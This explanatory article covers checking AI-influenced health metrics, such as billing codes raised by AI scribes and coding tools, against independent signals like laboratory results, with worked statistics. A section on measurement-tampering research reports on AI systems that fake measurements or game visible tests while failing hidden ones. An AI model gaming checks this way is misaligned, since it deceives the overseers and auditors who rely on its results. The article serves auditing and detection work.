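# Checking AI-influenced health metrics against independent signals

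## What a discordance check is and why clinical AI calls for one

A discordance check compares a figure that a hospital, clinic or insurer reports with a second measurement of the same thing from a different source. For example, the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of American insurers, found in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* that hospitals were recording anaemia after childbirth more often, while blood transfusions, which treat the severe cases, had not risen to match. These two figures alone are not enough to tell whether more mothers were anaemic, hospitals had begun to record mild anaemia that they used to leave out, or some of the new diagnoses were unsupported.

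AI software now drafts clinical notes, suggests billing codes and reminds staff what to record. Insurers and regulators use figures based on those notes and codes to pay for and judge health care. An *AI-influenceable metric* is a reported figure that such software can change, through notes, codes, prompts or the choice of patients, whether or not care changes. An *independent signal* measures the same condition or care using a source that the software cannot write to and that does not feed the metric, such as a laboratory result or a pharmacy's record of a filled prescription. *Discordance* is disagreement between the two, in level, in trend or patient by patient. Much of the evidence on such comparisons predates clinical AI and concerns people who misrecorded or gamed the figures without its help.

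### Codes, claims and what they pay

Nearly all American hospitals now keep notes, test results and orders in an electronic health record. After a visit or stay, a medical coder reads the record and assigns diagnosis codes, which are standard labels for diseases and symptoms, and codes for the services staff provided. The hospital sends these codes to the insurer in a bill called a claim. On a claim for a hospital stay, the principal diagnosis is the main reason for the admission, and any other condition listed is a secondary diagnosis.

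Secondary diagnoses matter because they can change how much a hospital is paid. Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, pays for most hospital stays by diagnosis-related group (DRG). It sorts each stay into a category of similar cases and pays a set price for that category. Adding one secondary diagnosis can move a stay from the version of a category without complications to the higher-priced version with them. Doctors instead bill office visits by level, up to level five, according to the complexity of the decisions or the time spent.

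The government pays private insurers a fixed sum for each member of their Medicare Advantage plans. Risk adjustment raises or lowers that sum according to how ill the member's diagnosis codes suggest they are, so that a plan does not lose money by enrolling sick people. Quality measures, which typically give the share of eligible patients who received recommended care or reached a target, often use the same codes to determine both who is eligible and who counts as a success.

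All of these figures depend on coded prevalence, the share of patients who have the diagnosis code. True prevalence is the share who have the disease. If *p* is the true prevalence, *s* the share of patients with the disease who receive the code and *f* the share of patients without it who receive the code by mistake, then coded prevalence is *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease. If coders catch 60 of them and wrongly label 9 of the other 900, coded prevalence is 6.9%. A new tool that finds 20 of the missed patients raises it to 8.9%, but so does a tool that adds the code to 20 more people without the disease, and the claims data look identical in the two cases. *Coding intensity*, meaning how many diagnoses, and how severe, a provider records for patients of a given true condition, can also rise for good reasons or bad ones.

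### How a tool moves the figure

An ambient scribe records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts a summary, which the doctor is supposed to check. Busy doctors leave things out of their notes, such as a long-standing condition they did not treat that day or the reasoning behind a decision. A scribe leaves out less, and Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, describe how the longer note affects payment. It supports a higher visit level, which pays the doctor more; it yields more of the diagnoses that count in risk adjustment, which pays the plan more; and in hospital it can shift a stay into a costlier DRG. They cite Riverside Health in Virginia, where risk-adjustment diagnoses per visit rose 14% with a scribe, and Texas Oncology, where diagnoses of all kinds rose from 3.0 to 4.1 per visit. The Riverside figure comes from the scribe's vendor, and neither figure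 comes with a check that the patients had the conditions.

A broader study, Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination*, followed six large health systems that had announced the use of AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits they billed at the top two levels rose by 7 to 12 percentage points for established patients and by 12 to 20 points for new ones. But the study has no comparison group, ambient scribes spread mainly in the last two years of that period, and new billing rules in 2021 changed how doctors choose a visit level. Trilliant's earlier national analysis had also found visit levels rising generally in doctors' offices, urgent care centres and emergency departments. It is therefore unclear how much of the increase at the six systems was caused by the scribes.

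AI scribes may also lower a coded rate. Castro, McCoy and colleagues (2026), in *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use*, compared 20,302 annual check-ups at two Massachusetts health systems. Notes from AI scribes averaged 13,629 characters, against 7,932 for doctors who worked without a scribe in the same period, and contained more about psychiatric symptoms. But 9% of the AI-scribed visits carried a depression code, against 12% of the unscribed ones. Patients in the two groups had the same average score on the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire, and antidepressant prescribing did not differ significantly. This is discordance, because the coded rate was lower with AI scribes while the other two signals were roughly the same, but it is in a direction that brings no billing advantage. Differences between the patients may explain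 part of the gap, since somewhat fewer in the AI group had a depression code from the previous two years (17% against 20%). After adjustment for that and other differences, the AI-scribed visits were still less likely to lead to any one of a depression code, an antidepressant or a referral.

**The search for codes.** Other tools read the notes and results in the finished record and propose codes for a human coder to accept or reject, and newer ones assign codes on their own. These tools can pick up a diagnosis that a doctor mentioned only once and a hurried coder would miss, or a borderline laboratory value that no doctor acted on. Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* describes one hospital whose complexity rating rose 6.7% after it announced a switch to AI, compared with 0.9% at other hospitals in its state. A single hospital selected by an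 interested party is not enough to show an effect.

On-screen reminders change what staff write down. Dai and colleagues point out that hospitals have long used alerts in the electronic record, since before AI, to nudge clinicians to add diagnoses for risk adjustment. AI lets a hospital target these alerts at patients for whom adding a missing entry would bring in more money. The effect on a quality measure depends on what staff are prompted to do. Reminding a nurse to give advice on smoking may lead to more patients getting it, but asking her to confirm that she gave it can raise the recorded rate even if she gives advice no more often.

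A model can also change which patients a metric counts. Suppose a clinic has 100 patients on its blood pressure register, 60 of whom have their pressure under control. A model searches the records for undiagnosed cases and finds 50 more, mostly mild, of whom 45 are already below the target. The clinic's reported control rate rises from 60% to 70% (105 of 150), though no patient's blood pressure has changed. Finding those patients may still be good medicine, and hospitals increasingly use models for related work. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports federal survey data showing that, among hospitals using AI, the share that used models to identify high-risk outpatients for follow-up grew by nine percentage points in a year.

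### Higher figures without deceit

Each of these routes can operate without anyone being dishonest. Developers tune software against something they can count, such as the number of suggested codes that coders accept or the revenue per claim. Each count is a proxy, or stand-in, for the complete and accurate record that everybody says they want. A version of the tool that adds more diagnoses does better on the proxy whether the extra diagnoses are true or merely defensible, so developers tend to keep that version. Vendors are fairly open about the commercial side. Dai and colleagues quote a 2025 funding announcement in which the scribe company Ambience Healthcare said that its platform "drives revenue-cycle performance".

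Trilliant Health thinks fraud is an unlikely explanation for its six systems, because it would take a conspiracy among vendors or among doctors at unrelated organisations. That seems right, but it doesn't rule out the proxy problem, because unrelated organisations will drift the same way if they buy software that developers have tuned to the same target.

People also change what they record in response to payment rules, even without AI. Medicare announced in 2018 that it would pay skilled nursing facilities according to their patients' clinical complexity. *Too Sick to be True?*, a study of the change, found that the facilities then recorded 0.83 more diagnoses per claim than hospital trends predicted, a rise of 7.1%. If a hospital installs a coding tool in the same year as a payment change, its diagnosis data will show the effects of both.

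Rising figures have plausible innocent explanations. Under-recording is common, and the vendors described in LaPointe's *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (2026) say their tools are correcting years of it. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) also points to an older and sicker population, the move of simple cases out of hospital and revised coding rules. As evidence of sicker patients, it cites the case-mix index, which rose about 5% between 2019 and 2024. But the index is the average payment weight of a hospital's DRGs, which coders determine. More thorough coding would raise it just as sicker patients would, so it can't be used to tell which happened. Days in intensive care would be a better test because coders can't change where a patient is treated.

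Insurers' evidence is also weak. Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026) summarises a closed workshop in January 2026 where people from health plans described an immediate jump in coding intensity when providers switched on their AI tools. If the jump was as sudden as they say, ageing cannot explain it. But the same jump would occur if the tools immediately began recording conditions that doctors had been omitting for years.

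### How many doctors and hospitals use the tools

The most recent official summary is *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), a July briefing from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. It describes tools that suggest codes for human review as "already in widespread use" and reports that the share of clinicians who use AI for documentation or coding rose from 21% in 2024 to 28% in 2026. The percentages come from the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), in which 1,342 doctors answered the question. A single answer option covered billing codes, medical charts and visit notes, so the results don't distinguish scribes from coding software. The survey may also miss coding software that runs in billing offices, where doctors may not see it.

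Adoption figures for hospitals are higher, because a hospital counts if any part of it uses the tool. Chang and colleagues found that 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Among those users, the share that applied it to simplify or automate billing rose from 36% to 61% in one year, or a little over four in ten of all hospitals. Their definition includes traditional statistical models, so not all of this is new technology. For scribes, TechTarget's *Two-thirds of Epic hospitals have adopted ambient AI tools* reports that 62.6% of hospitals using Epic, the largest supplier of electronic records, had adopted ambient AI by June 2025. Epic's customers make up 42.4% of hospitals, so that is at least a quarter of the national total. Adoption may be nearly complete among large health systems. The Peterson Health Technology Institute cites a survey in which every system that responded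 had adopted AI for clinical documentation.

Hospitals that adopt AI also differ from those that don't. In the federal survey, 86% of hospitals in a larger system used predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent ones. Comparing the coding of hospitals with and without AI therefore also means comparing big chains with small rural hospitals, whose patients and billing departments differ in many other ways.

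### What a check can deliver

A discordance check gives an auditor a reason to look at particular records. Qualified people must then audit the charts, reading each record to decide whether the evidence supported each code or documented act. Some insurers have penalised claims on suspicion, without this step. Dai and colleagues report that in October 2025 the insurer Cigna began automatically reducing many high-level visit claims by one level unless the documentation clearly supported the higher level. The American Hospital Association complains that insurers with such programmes cut payments without reading the chart and often reverse the cuts on appeal. The association has an interest in saying so, but its objection applies to any scheme that treats a statistical gap as proof about a single patient.

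Auditing an AI tool's own records doesn't remove the need for an outside signal. Trilliant Health argues that AI scribes make auditing easier because they create a digital record of every encounter, but GAO cautions that some tools may not keep the recordings or transcripts, and that few independent studies of accuracy exist. Even a complete recording only lets an auditor check the note against the conversation, which may repeat an earlier error. For example, a patient may agree in good faith that she has heart failure because her doctor told her so after reading a mistaken note in her file. To find out whether she has it, the auditor needs evidence independent of both the notes and the conversation, such as an ultrasound scan of her heart.

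## What makes a second signal independent

A heart scan is good evidence against a mistaken note in a patient's file, but less good if the cardiologist who reads the scan has seen the note and looks harder for the disease it names. Most second signals have some weakness of this sort. Four questions help to find it:

1. Can the AI tool, or the organisation that runs it, write to the signal?
2. Does the tool read the signal when it produces the metric?
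3. Does whoever produces the signal gain from the same movement in the metric?
4. Can the tool change the behaviour that generates the signal, for instance by prompting doctors to order more tests?

Each yes is a way for the signal to agree with the metric even though the metric is wrong.

### Data the tool can write

*Implementation of a Real-Time Documentation Assistance Tool* describes AutoDx, which staff at a 660-bed American teaching hospital built into their electronic record. AutoDx uses simple rules rather than a learned model to search the record for results that fit a diagnosis, then puts the diagnosis into the doctor's note. For some conditions, such as swelling of the brain, the doctor first picks from a short list, and the software files the choice as flowsheet data, alongside measurements such as vital signs. An auditor who later checked those diagnoses against flowsheet data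 could be comparing the tool's output with itself.

A second signal's independence depends as much on the organisation behind the tool as on the software. A hospital has little room to alter a result that a laboratory analyser sends straight to the record, but it has more room to alter a blood pressure reading, which a nurse may type in by hand.

A test result that nobody has altered can expose a false diagnosis years later. In June 2026, HealthFair, which ran mobile health checks for insurers, and its parent company, Matrix, settled federal allegations of false diagnosis codes. The government accused HealthFair of reporting heart failure and irregular heart rhythms in patients whose tests showed neither, according to ArentFox Schiff's *New DOJ Health Care Fraud Unit Secures Six Trial Convictions*. Becker's *Health plan vendors, founder to pay $57M over Medicare Advantage fraud allegations*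 dates the alleged conduct to 2015–2017, well before current AI tools existed.

### Data the tool has already read

Suppose a hospital checks its anaemia codes against haemoglobin, the blood protein that anaemic patients have too little of. Of 1,000 patients, 200 have at least one low result. Eighty of those have anaemia that a careful doctor would diagnose. The other 120 have a single low result with a temporary cause, such as intravenous fluid diluting the blood. Doctors and coders working by hand give the code to 60 of the 80 and 10 of the 120. Then the hospital installs a tool that proposes the anaemia code whenever any haemoglobin result is low, and coders accept every proposal.

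All 200 patients now have the code, and the share of codes that are right has fallen from 86% to 40%. But the comparison with the laboratory looks better, with the number of patients who have a low result and no code down from 130 to zero. This happened because the tool copied the laboratory value into the code, and the check then compared the copy with the original.

Let *D* stand for whether the patient has the disease, *C* for the code and *L* for the laboratory signal. A check is most informative when errors in the code and the signal are unrelated, so that among patients with the same true condition P(*C*, *L* | *D*) = P(*C* | *D*) × P(*L* | *D*). A patient with both the code and the low result is then more likely to have the disease than a patient with the code alone. If the tool sets *C* only from *L*, the two always match, and the laboratory signal adds no information about the disease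 once the code is known, so P(*D* | *C*, *L*) = P(*D* | *C*).

To question an anaemia diagnosis based on a low haemoglobin value, an auditor needs evidence of what happened next. Treatment data can show whether the patient received blood or iron, and a chart audit can show whether a clinician considered the low value important. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's comparison of anaemia codes with transfusions is therefore a harder test than a comparison with haemoglobin would be, though it is not conclusive.

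AutoDx is a real tool that works this way. It writes some diagnoses from a single data element and others, such as low potassium, from a laboratory value plus an order to correct it. After a neurological intensive care unit adopted it in 2022, the unit's case-mix index rose from 4.00 to 4.55. Staff checked small batches of entries against the intended diagnostic criteria, but that mainly confirms that the rules fired as designed. The study found no significant change in length of stay or deaths, each compared with the number expected for patients that ill. Those comparisons are not independent either, because risk models calculate the expected number partly from recorded diagnoses. Plain counts of days and deaths would have been better. *AutoDX 2.0* (Cerasale, Strong and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool of the same name that uses laboratory thresholds, vital signs and medications, and lists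 improving the diagnoses that affect hospital rankings among the tool's goals.

Commercial AI products read even more of the patient's record. SmarterDx, whose software reviews charts before the hospital sends the bill, lists notes, laboratory results, medications, vital signs, orders and imaging among its inputs. AKASA, another vendor, describes a similar range. So an auditor can't get an independent signal simply by switching from laboratory results to drug orders. The auditor should instead find out what the tool used for each diagnosis. SmarterDx advertises that its software shows the evidence behind every finding, and an auditor could use such a display to exclude those items as second signals.

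A tool that reads the laboratory result can still make a correct diagnosis. *Generative AI in Admission Notes and Diagnostic Completeness* (2026), a University of Iowa study, compared AI-drafted and human-written notes for 22 hospital admissions. The hospital's documentation staff judged that the record supported 101 of the 104 secondary diagnoses the AI had identified, and 94 were new and relevant to quality measures. This is decent evidence that doctors leave diagnoses out of their notes, but weaker evidence that the patients had the conditions, because the staff checked the diagnoses against the same record the AI had used to draft its notes.

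Medical researchers have long called this problem incorporation bias. A test looks more accurate than it is when it forms part of the standard used to judge it. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* distinguishes this from diagnostic review bias, in which the person judging the standard already knows the test's result, like the cardiologist who has read the note. Both are common. *Early-Onset Neonatal Sepsis*, a review of 18 studies of a blood test for infection in newborns, found that in 10 of them the rival test was also part of the standard. Only 2 of the 18 reported whether the people interpreting the results were blinded.

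### Who gains, and whose behaviour changes

A second provider's claims are a weak check on an insurer's diagnoses if the provider shares the revenue those diagnoses bring in. Monogram Health, a company that treats patients at home, paid $2.4 million in August 2026 to settle allegations that it submitted inaccurate codes for malnutrition, angina and other conditions between 2021 and 2023. Becker's *Physician's whistleblower suit leads to $2.4M Medicare Advantage settlement* reports that Monogram received a percentage of the higher payments that its affiliated Medicare Advantage plans received. Agreement between Monogram's codes and a plan's would have been poor evidence that the codes were accurate, because both companies earned more when patients looked sicker.

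Device makers can have a similar interest. The Justice Department's *Semler Scientific Inc. and Bard Peripheral Vascular Inc. to Pay Nearly $37M* announced a settlement with a manufacturer and its former distributor over Medicare claims for tests used to diagnose narrowed leg arteries. The allegations concerned billing, but a company that profits from each test is not a neutral source of data on how common the disease is.

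The question about behaviour is harder to answer because the tool is often meant to change what staff do. When AutoDx found a low potassium level and no order to correct it, it showed the doctor a prompt. In the early version, the doctor could either break the tool's link to explain the omission or leave the note, order the potassium and refresh the text. The second option produced a diagnosis and a matching treatment order. *Qventus Launches AI-Powered Care Gap and Coding Automation Suite for EHR Workflows* (Pennic, 2026) describes a newer product that identifies missed diagnoses, coordinates the treatment and completes the documentation, starting with malnutrition. If it works as described, the code and the care record will match because one system arranged both.

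That agreement may be entirely good, since a malnourished patient who gets a dietitian's help has benefited, whatever prompted it. The worry is cheap treatment that is easy to order, such as a supplement the patient hardly needed. A transfusion is a better signal than an order for iron tablets, because few doctors would give blood just to support a code.

Extra testing can also distort a signal even if nobody alters the laboratory's data. Laboratories commonly set a normal range to cover the middle 95% of healthy people, so about 2.5% of healthy people fall below it on any one test. If repeated results were unrelated, a healthy person's chance of at least one low value in *n* tests would be 1 − 0.975ⁿ, or 22% for ten tests. Results from the same person are correlated, so the true figure is lower, but it still rises with more tests. A tool that prompts daily blood tests will therefore increase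 the number of patients who appear anaemic. An auditor can limit this effect by using only the first result after admission.

### Seven signals compared

These grades assume that the coding tool reads the hospital's entire electronic record. "Strong" means the signal is largely free of the problem in that column.

| Signal | Tool and operator cannot write to it | Tool does not read it | Producer does not gain | Tool cannot change the behaviour behind it |
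|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyser results | Strong if the machine sends them directly | Weak | Partial: the hospital may own the laboratory | Partial: more tests find more abnormal values |
| Pharmacy fills | Strong for an outside pharmacy | Partial: the tool reads orders, and fills if the record imports them | Partial: the pharmacy earns from sales, not codes | Partial: prompts can lead to prescriptions |
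| Another provider's claims | Strong if ownership is separate | Partial: shared records may include them | Weak if both share in risk-adjusted payments | Partial: the other provider may copy the diagnosis |
| Device logs | Strong if taken from the device itself | Partial: many devices feed the record | Partial: the maker may profit from use | Partial: staff may use the device more often |
| Payroll records | Partial: the employer keeps them | Strong | Partial: the employer may want staffing to look high | Strong |
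| Death registers | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong, unless care itself changes |
| Blinded human review | Strong if the reviewers are outsiders | Partial: reviewers and tool share a chart | Partial: depends on who pays the reviewers | Partial: the chart includes prompted care |

Death registers are the most independent of these signals, but they answer the fewest questions. They can't show whether a living patient has anaemia, and even the cause of death is less independent than the fact of death, because the certifying doctor may have read the patient's record. Payroll data are useful mainly for checking reported staffing. For most diagnoses, an auditor will have to combine imperfect signals and should pick ones with different weaknesses, since a second laboratory test adds little to the first if the tool reads both.

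### How a known check wears out

Even a well-chosen signal can lose its independence once people know their results depend on it. Nursing homes offer a recent example that doesn't involve AI. Medicare publishes the share of each home's long-stay residents who receive antipsychotic drugs, leaving out residents with schizophrenia and two other conditions. Since January 2026, a diagnosis on the home's own assessment has excluded a resident only if insurance claims support it.

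Provider Magazine's *Understanding the Long Stay Antipsychotic Quality Measure* advises clinical leaders at nursing homes to ask doctors to review the drugs at each visit, along with the diagnosis that justifies them, "so they can be included on the claim". It also recommends that staff arrange for doctors to stop unnecessary antipsychotics before the pharmacy fills them, since one filled prescription counts against the home even if the resident never takes a dose.

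This is sensible advice for a home with honest records. A resident who has schizophrenia should have it on her claims, and stopping an unneeded drug early is good care. But a home with a false diagnosis can take the same steps, and the claim will then match the assessment. The home only has to raise the diagnosis at a visit, because the doctor files the claim. False diagnoses are a known problem. In March 2026, the American Society of Consultant Pharmacists (ASCP, 2026) welcomed a federal inspector general's report on inappropriate schizophrenia diagnoses that masked misuse of the drugs. There is no evidence yet that homes are using the new advice in this way.

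Software can adapt to a check without anyone planning it. Suppose an insurer rejects anaemia codes unless the patient has a low haemoglobin value, and a vendor tunes its tool using data on which codes are accepted. Later versions will propose anaemia where there is a low value and avoid it elsewhere, even for patients whose anaemia is clear from other evidence. If the insurer also starts requiring an iron prescription, the vendor has a reason to add a prompt to prescribe iron. After each round the check finds fewer mismatches, and the insurer can't tell from its own figures how much of the improvement is real.

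### Keeping a signal independent

A read-only feed is the simplest protection. The laboratory or pharmacy sends its data directly to the auditor before the data enter the hospital's record, and nobody at the hospital can edit the auditor's copy. This prevents tampering and careless overwriting, but not shared inputs, because the tool can still read the hospital's copy. To avoid shared inputs, the hospital would have to keep some data away from the tool, for example by reserving transfusion records for checking anaemia codes. The tool would then miss some diagnoses that the reserved data would have revealed.

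An auditor can also keep the choice of signal secret. Hospitals could fairly object to penalties under rules they have never seen, so a regulator might publish a list of signals and choose among them only after the reporting period has ended. Preparing records to match ten signals takes staff more work than matching one known signal, and for many diagnoses the easiest way to match all ten is to record the diagnosis accurately. However, changing the signal every quarter makes trends harder to see.

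Random audits cover the records in which metric and signal agree, which every discordance check leaves out. In the anaemia example, all 120 wrong codes are in that group. Even a small random sample can reveal a problem. If 3% of agreeing records were unsupported, a sample of 99 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. Sampling is weaker as a deterrent. A hospital that faces a 2% chance of review and, when caught, only has to repay the money keeps on average 98% of the gain from unsupported codes, unless the auditor applies the sample's error rate to all similar claims.

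The reviewers also need protection from the tool's influence. *METRIC (MREnterography or ulTRasound in Crohn's disease)*, the protocol for a trial of bowel scans, discusses panels that first form an opinion without the scans under study, then see those scans before deciding. A chart audit could likewise hide the proposed code and any AI-drafted text until reviewers had judged the results and treatment. The METRIC researchers considered this staged review too slow and labour-intensive for their large trial, but it is more manageable in a hospital audit of a hundred charts.

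### Research on measurement tampering

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studies a more extreme version of the problem, measurement tampering, in which an AI system manipulates several measurements to give the false appearance of a good result. In one of the paper's four datasets, short computer programs either keep a diamond in a virtual vault or remove it. Three measurements report the vault's shine, hardness and description. A program can take the diamond, leave an equally hard rock and rewrite the other two measurements, so that all three wrongly indicate a diamond.

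The detector starts with some trusted cases, simple enough that the measurements are known to be right, and many untrusted ones where they may not be. It has to tell real successes from fake ones without seeing the correct answers for the untrusted cases. One of the better methods learns from failed tampering. If someone hacks only one of two security cameras, the footage will conflict, and a detector can use such conflicts to learn what tampering looks like inside the model. This method did better than simple ones on three datasets. On the fourth, which asked whether a computer function was correct given its test results, no new method beat the simplest ones. Roger and colleagues also wrote the discrepancies themselves, so no AI system was trying to evade detection.

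Later work has had mixed success. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) trained models to answer correctly in some contexts and by a faulty rule in others, then tested detectors that looked for unusual internal activity. None worked across all models and tasks. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) had ordinary language models judge from transcripts whether other models had cheated. The best were right about 93% of the time, but the four strongest models that completed every dataset were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on long transcripts in which the AI had used tools.

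*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest parallel to a discordance check. They gave a coding model programming problems with visible tests and kept 12 further tests per problem hidden. Passing the visible tests while failing the hidden ones is discordance with an undisclosed signal. Jiang and colleagues did not treat it as proof of cheating, because a program without a shortcut can fail too, so they also had a separate model examine the code for shortcuts, much as an auditor examines a chart. Most of their examples came from prompts that encouraged shortcuts; under a neutral prompt, only 0.9% of 4,000 attempts contained one. When they trained the coding model with a penalty based on their detector, the cheating share of passing solutions fell from 82–91% to 1–5%, and the detector stayed accurate as the model changed. A check can therefore remain accurate when a model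 is trained against it, but this detector read the model's internal activity, which a hospital's auditor usually can't do.

Hospitals differ from these experiments in other ways. Software, a doctor, a coder and a payment rule all shape a billed diagnosis, and no hidden test can quickly show whether it is true. Disagreement between signals is also weaker evidence in medicine, because patients miss blood tests and fill prescriptions elsewhere. Roger and colleagues point out that an innocent mistake could also make the measurements conflict in their function-correctness dataset. That dataset is probably the most like a hospital of their four, and it is the one where their new methods failed.

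## How discordance is calculated

Suppose a network of clinics with 50,000 adult patients installs an AI coding tool, and an auditor wants to compare one diagnosis code with laboratory results. The steps are the same for other codes and signals. Before counting anything, the auditor has to decide which patients to include, over what period, and which laboratory results count as evidence of the disease.

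### Setting up the count

The population should contain everyone who could have received the code and whose test results the auditor could have seen. Selection must not depend on the code. *Assessing the quality of electronic health record data* reports that, at a Florida health system, 98.6% of patients with a high result on HbA1c, a blood test for diabetes, also had a diabetes diagnosis. But the researchers drew these patients from a group already known to have type 2 diabetes, which largely excludes people with unrecorded diabetes.

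Tests done elsewhere also distort the count. *Why NHS hospital co-morbidity research may be wrong* used both codes and HbA1c to find diabetes in English cancer patients. Some patients had only one of the two indicators. Among them, the share with an abnormal HbA1c but no code was markedly larger when the researchers included only people from the area served by the hospital's blood laboratory. Presumably many people in the wider group had their blood tested at laboratories whose results the hospital couldn't see.

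The time window has to be the same length before and after the tool is introduced, since a longer window captures more codes and more abnormal results. The auditor should also write down the signal's definition before looking at the codes, because someone who chooses the cut-off afterwards can make the gap almost any size. The definition should specify the test, the cut-off, the number of abnormal results required, and how to handle patients who were never tested.

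The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) advises manufacturers to construct any new reference standard independently of the new test's results, ideally before collecting specimens. It also warns against discarding unclear results. One option is to do the calculation twice, counting the unclear results first as positive and then as negative. An auditor can do the same with untested patients.

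### The two-by-two table

The auditor then links the codes to the laboratory results, patient by patient, and sorts everyone into four groups. A *code-only patient* has the diagnosis code but not the signal, and a *signal-only patient* has the signal but not the code. These are the network's figures for the year before the tool and the year after:

| | Before: signal | Before: no signal | After: signal | After: no signal |
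|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Code** | 4,200 (*a*) | 300 (*b*) | 4,500 | 1,000 |
| **No code** | 800 (*c*) | 44,700 (*d*) | 600 | 43,900 |

All the usual measures come from these four counts:

| Measure | Formula | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded prevalence | (*a* + *b*) / *n* | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Signal-defined prevalence | (*a* + *c*) / *n* | 10.0% | 10.2% |
| Ratio of coded to signal-defined prevalence | (*a* + *b*) / (*a* + *c*) | 0.90 | 1.08 |
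| Capture rate (sensitivity) | *a* / (*a* + *c*) | 84.0% | 88.2% |
| Specificity | *d* / (*b* + *d*) | 99.3% | 97.8% |
| Positive predictive value | *a* / (*a* + *b*) | 93.3% | 81.8% |
| Code-only share | *b* / (*a* + *b*) | 6.7% | 18.2% |

The *capture rate* is the share of patients with the signal who also have the code. Statisticians call this sensitivity when the signal is a trustworthy standard. Specificity is the share of patients without the signal who also lack the code. Positive predictive value is the share of coded patients who have the signal, and the *code-only share* is the share of coded patients who don't.

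After deployment, 1,000 more patients have the code. The number with both the code and the signal rose by 300, and the number with the code alone rose by 700. These are net figures, because some patients will have lost a code or had a normal test in the second year. Of the 300, 84 would be expected without the tool, because 100 more patients had the signal than before and 84 of them would have had the code at the old capture rate. The other 216 come from better capture.

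The tool probably helped, since fewer patients with abnormal results lack the code. Its use also coincided with many codes that laboratory results don't support. Specificity fell by only 1.6 percentage points because the extra code-only patients are a small fraction of the roughly 45,000 people without the signal. For a fairly uncommon diagnosis, the code-only share shows this kind of change more clearly.

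Faulty linkage can produce the same pattern. If 2% of the laboratory records in the first year had failed to match a patient, 84 people with both a code and a signal would have appeared as code-only. The code-only share would have been 8.5% instead of 6.7%, with no change in coding. The auditor therefore needs to report each year's match rate with the results.

### What totals hide

Hospitals often publish only totals, in which case the ratio is the only one of these comparisons an outsider can calculate. It equals the capture rate divided by the positive predictive value (0.84 / 0.933 = 0.90 in the first year). A ratio of 1 therefore means only that the two percentages are equal, and both could be 50%. If the network's extra codes arrived gradually, its ratio passed through 1.00 on the way from 0.90 to 1.08. Anyone looking only at the totals at that point would have thought the coding was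 perfect, even though unsupported codes were increasing.

McNemar's test, the standard significance test for two proportions in the same patients, also misses disagreements that cancel out. The test, explained in *Biostatistics*, calculates (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*), where *b* is the number of code-only patients and *c* is the number of signal-only patients. If there are 800 of each, the result is zero.

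Errors also offset each other in real records. *Use of electronic health records from a statewide health information exchange* compared diagnoses for 72,356 Utah patients in two databases in 2015. Hypertension prevalence was 20.7% in one health system's own records and 16.8% in the state's shared records, a difference of about 2,800 people. But the shared records contained the diagnosis for only 57.4% of the patients who had it in the system's records, and 29.4% of the patients with the diagnosis in the shared records did not have it in the system's. Roughly 10,000 patients therefore had the diagnosis in only one database. Both databases used diagnosis codes, so even two copies of what should be the same information can differ this much.

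Overall agreement, (*a* + *d*) / *n*, is no better. In the hypothetical network it falls only from 97.8% to 96.8%, because patients with neither code nor signal make up most of the sum. The FDA discourages relying on overall agreement for this reason.

### When the signal is wrong too

Strictly speaking, sensitivity and specificity describe how well the code identifies people who truly have the disease. The laboratory signal can also be wrong, so every measure in the table is relative to that signal. In such cases the FDA wants test makers to say "positive percent agreement" instead of "sensitivity", although the arithmetic is identical. According to its guidance, no statistical method can determine which is wrong when a new test and an imperfect comparator disagree.

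Small errors in the comparator can noticeably lower a test's apparent accuracy. In *The effect of uncertainty in patient classification on diagnostic performance estimations*, McHugh, Snyder and Yager (2019) simulated a test with 97% sensitivity and 85% specificity on 100 patients with a disease and 100 without. When they randomly reversed 5% of the comparator's classifications, the test's apparent sensitivity fell to 93% and its apparent specificity to 79%.

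Random errors make good coding look worse, but errors shared by the tool and the signal can make it look better, as when both depend on the same misleading blood sample. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a hypothetical example in which the comparator finds only half of the true cases. A test that really detects 80% of cases still appears to detect 80% if its errors are unrelated to the comparator's. If the two tend to detect and miss the same cases, with a correlation of 0.4, the test appears to detect 96%.

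A chart audit of a random sample can provide a better standard, and with it an estimate of true prevalence. In terms of the code's sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp), the earlier formula linking coded prevalence to true prevalence *p* is

coded prevalence = Se·*p* + (1 − Sp)(1 − *p*).

Solving for *p* gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, named after the two researchers who published it in 1978:

*p* = (coded prevalence + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

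Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, stress that the sensitivity and specificity must hold for the population in question. An AI tool is likely to break that condition. Suppose, for simplicity, that the laboratory signal in the network is always right. With the first year's sensitivity of 84.0% and specificity of 99.3%, the formula converts a coded prevalence of 9.0% into the correct 10.0%. In the second year, the same two values convert 11.0% into 12.4%, when the true figure is 10.2%. Most of the apparent rise in disease comes from a change in coding. The auditor therefore has to estimate both values again after deployment and after any major update to the tool.

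The formula sometimes gives an impossible answer. At a specificity of 99.3%, about 0.7% of healthy patients should receive the code by mistake. For a clinic with a coded prevalence of 0.5%, the formula would therefore give a negative number of sick people. Either the borrowed specificity is wrong for that clinic or the low count is due to chance.

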